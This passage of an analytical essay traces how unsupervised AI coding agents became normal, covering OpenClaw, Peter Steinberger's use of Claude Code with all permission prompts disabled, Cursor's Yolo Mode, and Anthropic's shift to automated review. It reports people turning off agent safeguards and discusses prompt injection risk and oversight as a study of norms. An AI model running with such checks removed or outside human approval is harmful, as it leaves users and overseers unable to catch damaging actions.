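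The customers Anthropic chose to feature still use judgement about when to supervise agents. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m., and the engineer found three finished sets of changes in the morning. The same engineer goes back to manual review when Claude comments on a colleague's code. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Both supervise more closely when a mistake could do more damage, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes work. But the article, which Anthropic published a week before it changed the default, also presents an agent working all night as an ordinary convenience.

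### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the agent that did most to popularise full autonomy, came from one programmer, Peter Steinberger, an Austrian who had sold his software company. He first published it in November 2025 under another name. The program is free and open-source, runs on the user's own computer, and connects to a model such as Claude or GPT. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) describes it as an "always on" agent that manages e-mail, controls a web browser, and can be instructed through WhatsApp or Telegram. By early February 2026 it had more than 145,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. QOSHE's *These 6 quotes from OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger hint at the future* (2026) contrasts it with the large companies' agents, which allowed far less autonomy.

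OpenClaw could access private accounts and also read messages from strangers, a combination that makes prompt injection most harmful. One of its maintainers warned that it was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line. Sam Altman declined to install it for a friend because that was "clearly not a good idea yet".

Weeks later, on 15 February, Altman announced that Steinberger was joining OpenAI. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also tried to recruit him. The hiring is consistent with Altman's caution, since a company can hire someone to build a safer version. Steinberger wrote in a post quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026) that he now wanted to build an agent "even my mum can use", and that this would take much more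 thought about safety. But other developers could see that releasing an agent too risky for a friend's computer had led to offers from two of the world's largest AI companies.

The enthusiasm soon reached people who sell to businesses. In March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience that every company needed "an OpenClaw strategy" (Heath, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips that such agents run on, so Huang had an interest in promoting them. But the new norm was not universal. That same month, Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw in government agencies, state-owned companies and banks.

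OpenClaw is a difficult example for Anthropic's critics because no safety-focused lab launched it. Anthropic's best-known involvement was a trademark complaint about one of its earlier names, Clawdbot, a play on Claude. If one person could write a prototype in an hour and attract a huge following within months, agents with very little supervision would probably have become popular whatever Anthropic did.

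Steinberger had learned to work this way on Claude Code, which is awkward for Anthropic's defenders. *Claude Code is my computer* (Steinberger, 2025) describes two months of running it on his everyday Mac with every permission prompt turned off, although he knew that Anthropic's documentation reserved this mode for containers without internet access. He kept hourly backups, reported "zero incidents" and recommended the practice to readers who were comfortable with the risk. He also complained that Warp, a rival command-line program, asked for approval of each command and had no equivalent mode. He attributed this to a different view of safety and hoped that Warp would eventually follow Claude Code.

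This closely fits what Rehberger describes, and Steinberger went on to build OpenClaw, the most widely discussed autonomous agent of the following winter. That doesn't prove that Claude Code led to OpenClaw. Steinberger told an interviewer that he built the first version because he was annoyed that nothing like it existed, and he might have been just as annoyed after using another company's tool.

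### How much of the shift came from Anthropic

Unsupervised coding agents existed before Anthropic released one. Cursor's "Yolo Mode" let an agent run commands without asking in December 2024, two months before Claude Code's preview. Mitchell and colleagues were already describing an industry that had begun to market agents in late 2024. OpenAI's customers also turned off safeguards. The demand for fewer interruptions came mainly from users, and every developer of a coding agent met it.

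Anthropic did influence how that demand was met. Codex CLI's mode for working without asking for approval came with a sandbox from the start, but Claude Code's did not. Anthropic gave its version an alarming name and warned people about it, but Steinberger and many others used it anyway, and at least some of them joked about the warning or took pride in ignoring it. Anthropic could have required a sandbox for unattended work. Some developers would then have switched to a less restrictive tool, but the rest would have got used to agents working autonomously within limits.

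The August 2026 change of default is easier to attribute. Before it, new users kept at least some manual approval in about 80% of their sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than half. Once automated review became the default, many of these sessions would have started without routine approval prompts, though the users had not chosen to supervise less. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. No other company's decision explains this increase, and OpenAI still leaves its reviewer optional.

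This step towards autonomy also had the most evidence behind it. Anthropic had tested the reviewer against people, paid outsiders to attack it and published its failure rates, whereas the developers who turned off every prompt in 2025 had little evidence beyond their own good luck. So although the default clearly made unsupervised agents seem more normal, it is a poor example of deviance, at least for programmers. This argument is weaker for Anthropic's general-purpose apps, which the published tests didn't cover.

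None of this shows what would have happened if Anthropic had launched Claude Code later. No one seems to have surveyed programmers before and after its release about what they would let an agent do alone, and the usage figures start after it was already popular. Cursor's earlier mode and the similar behaviour of Codex users suggest that a delay of a few months would have made little difference to the norm. A sandbox that was on from the first day might have mattered more, because people would have formed their habits while using it.
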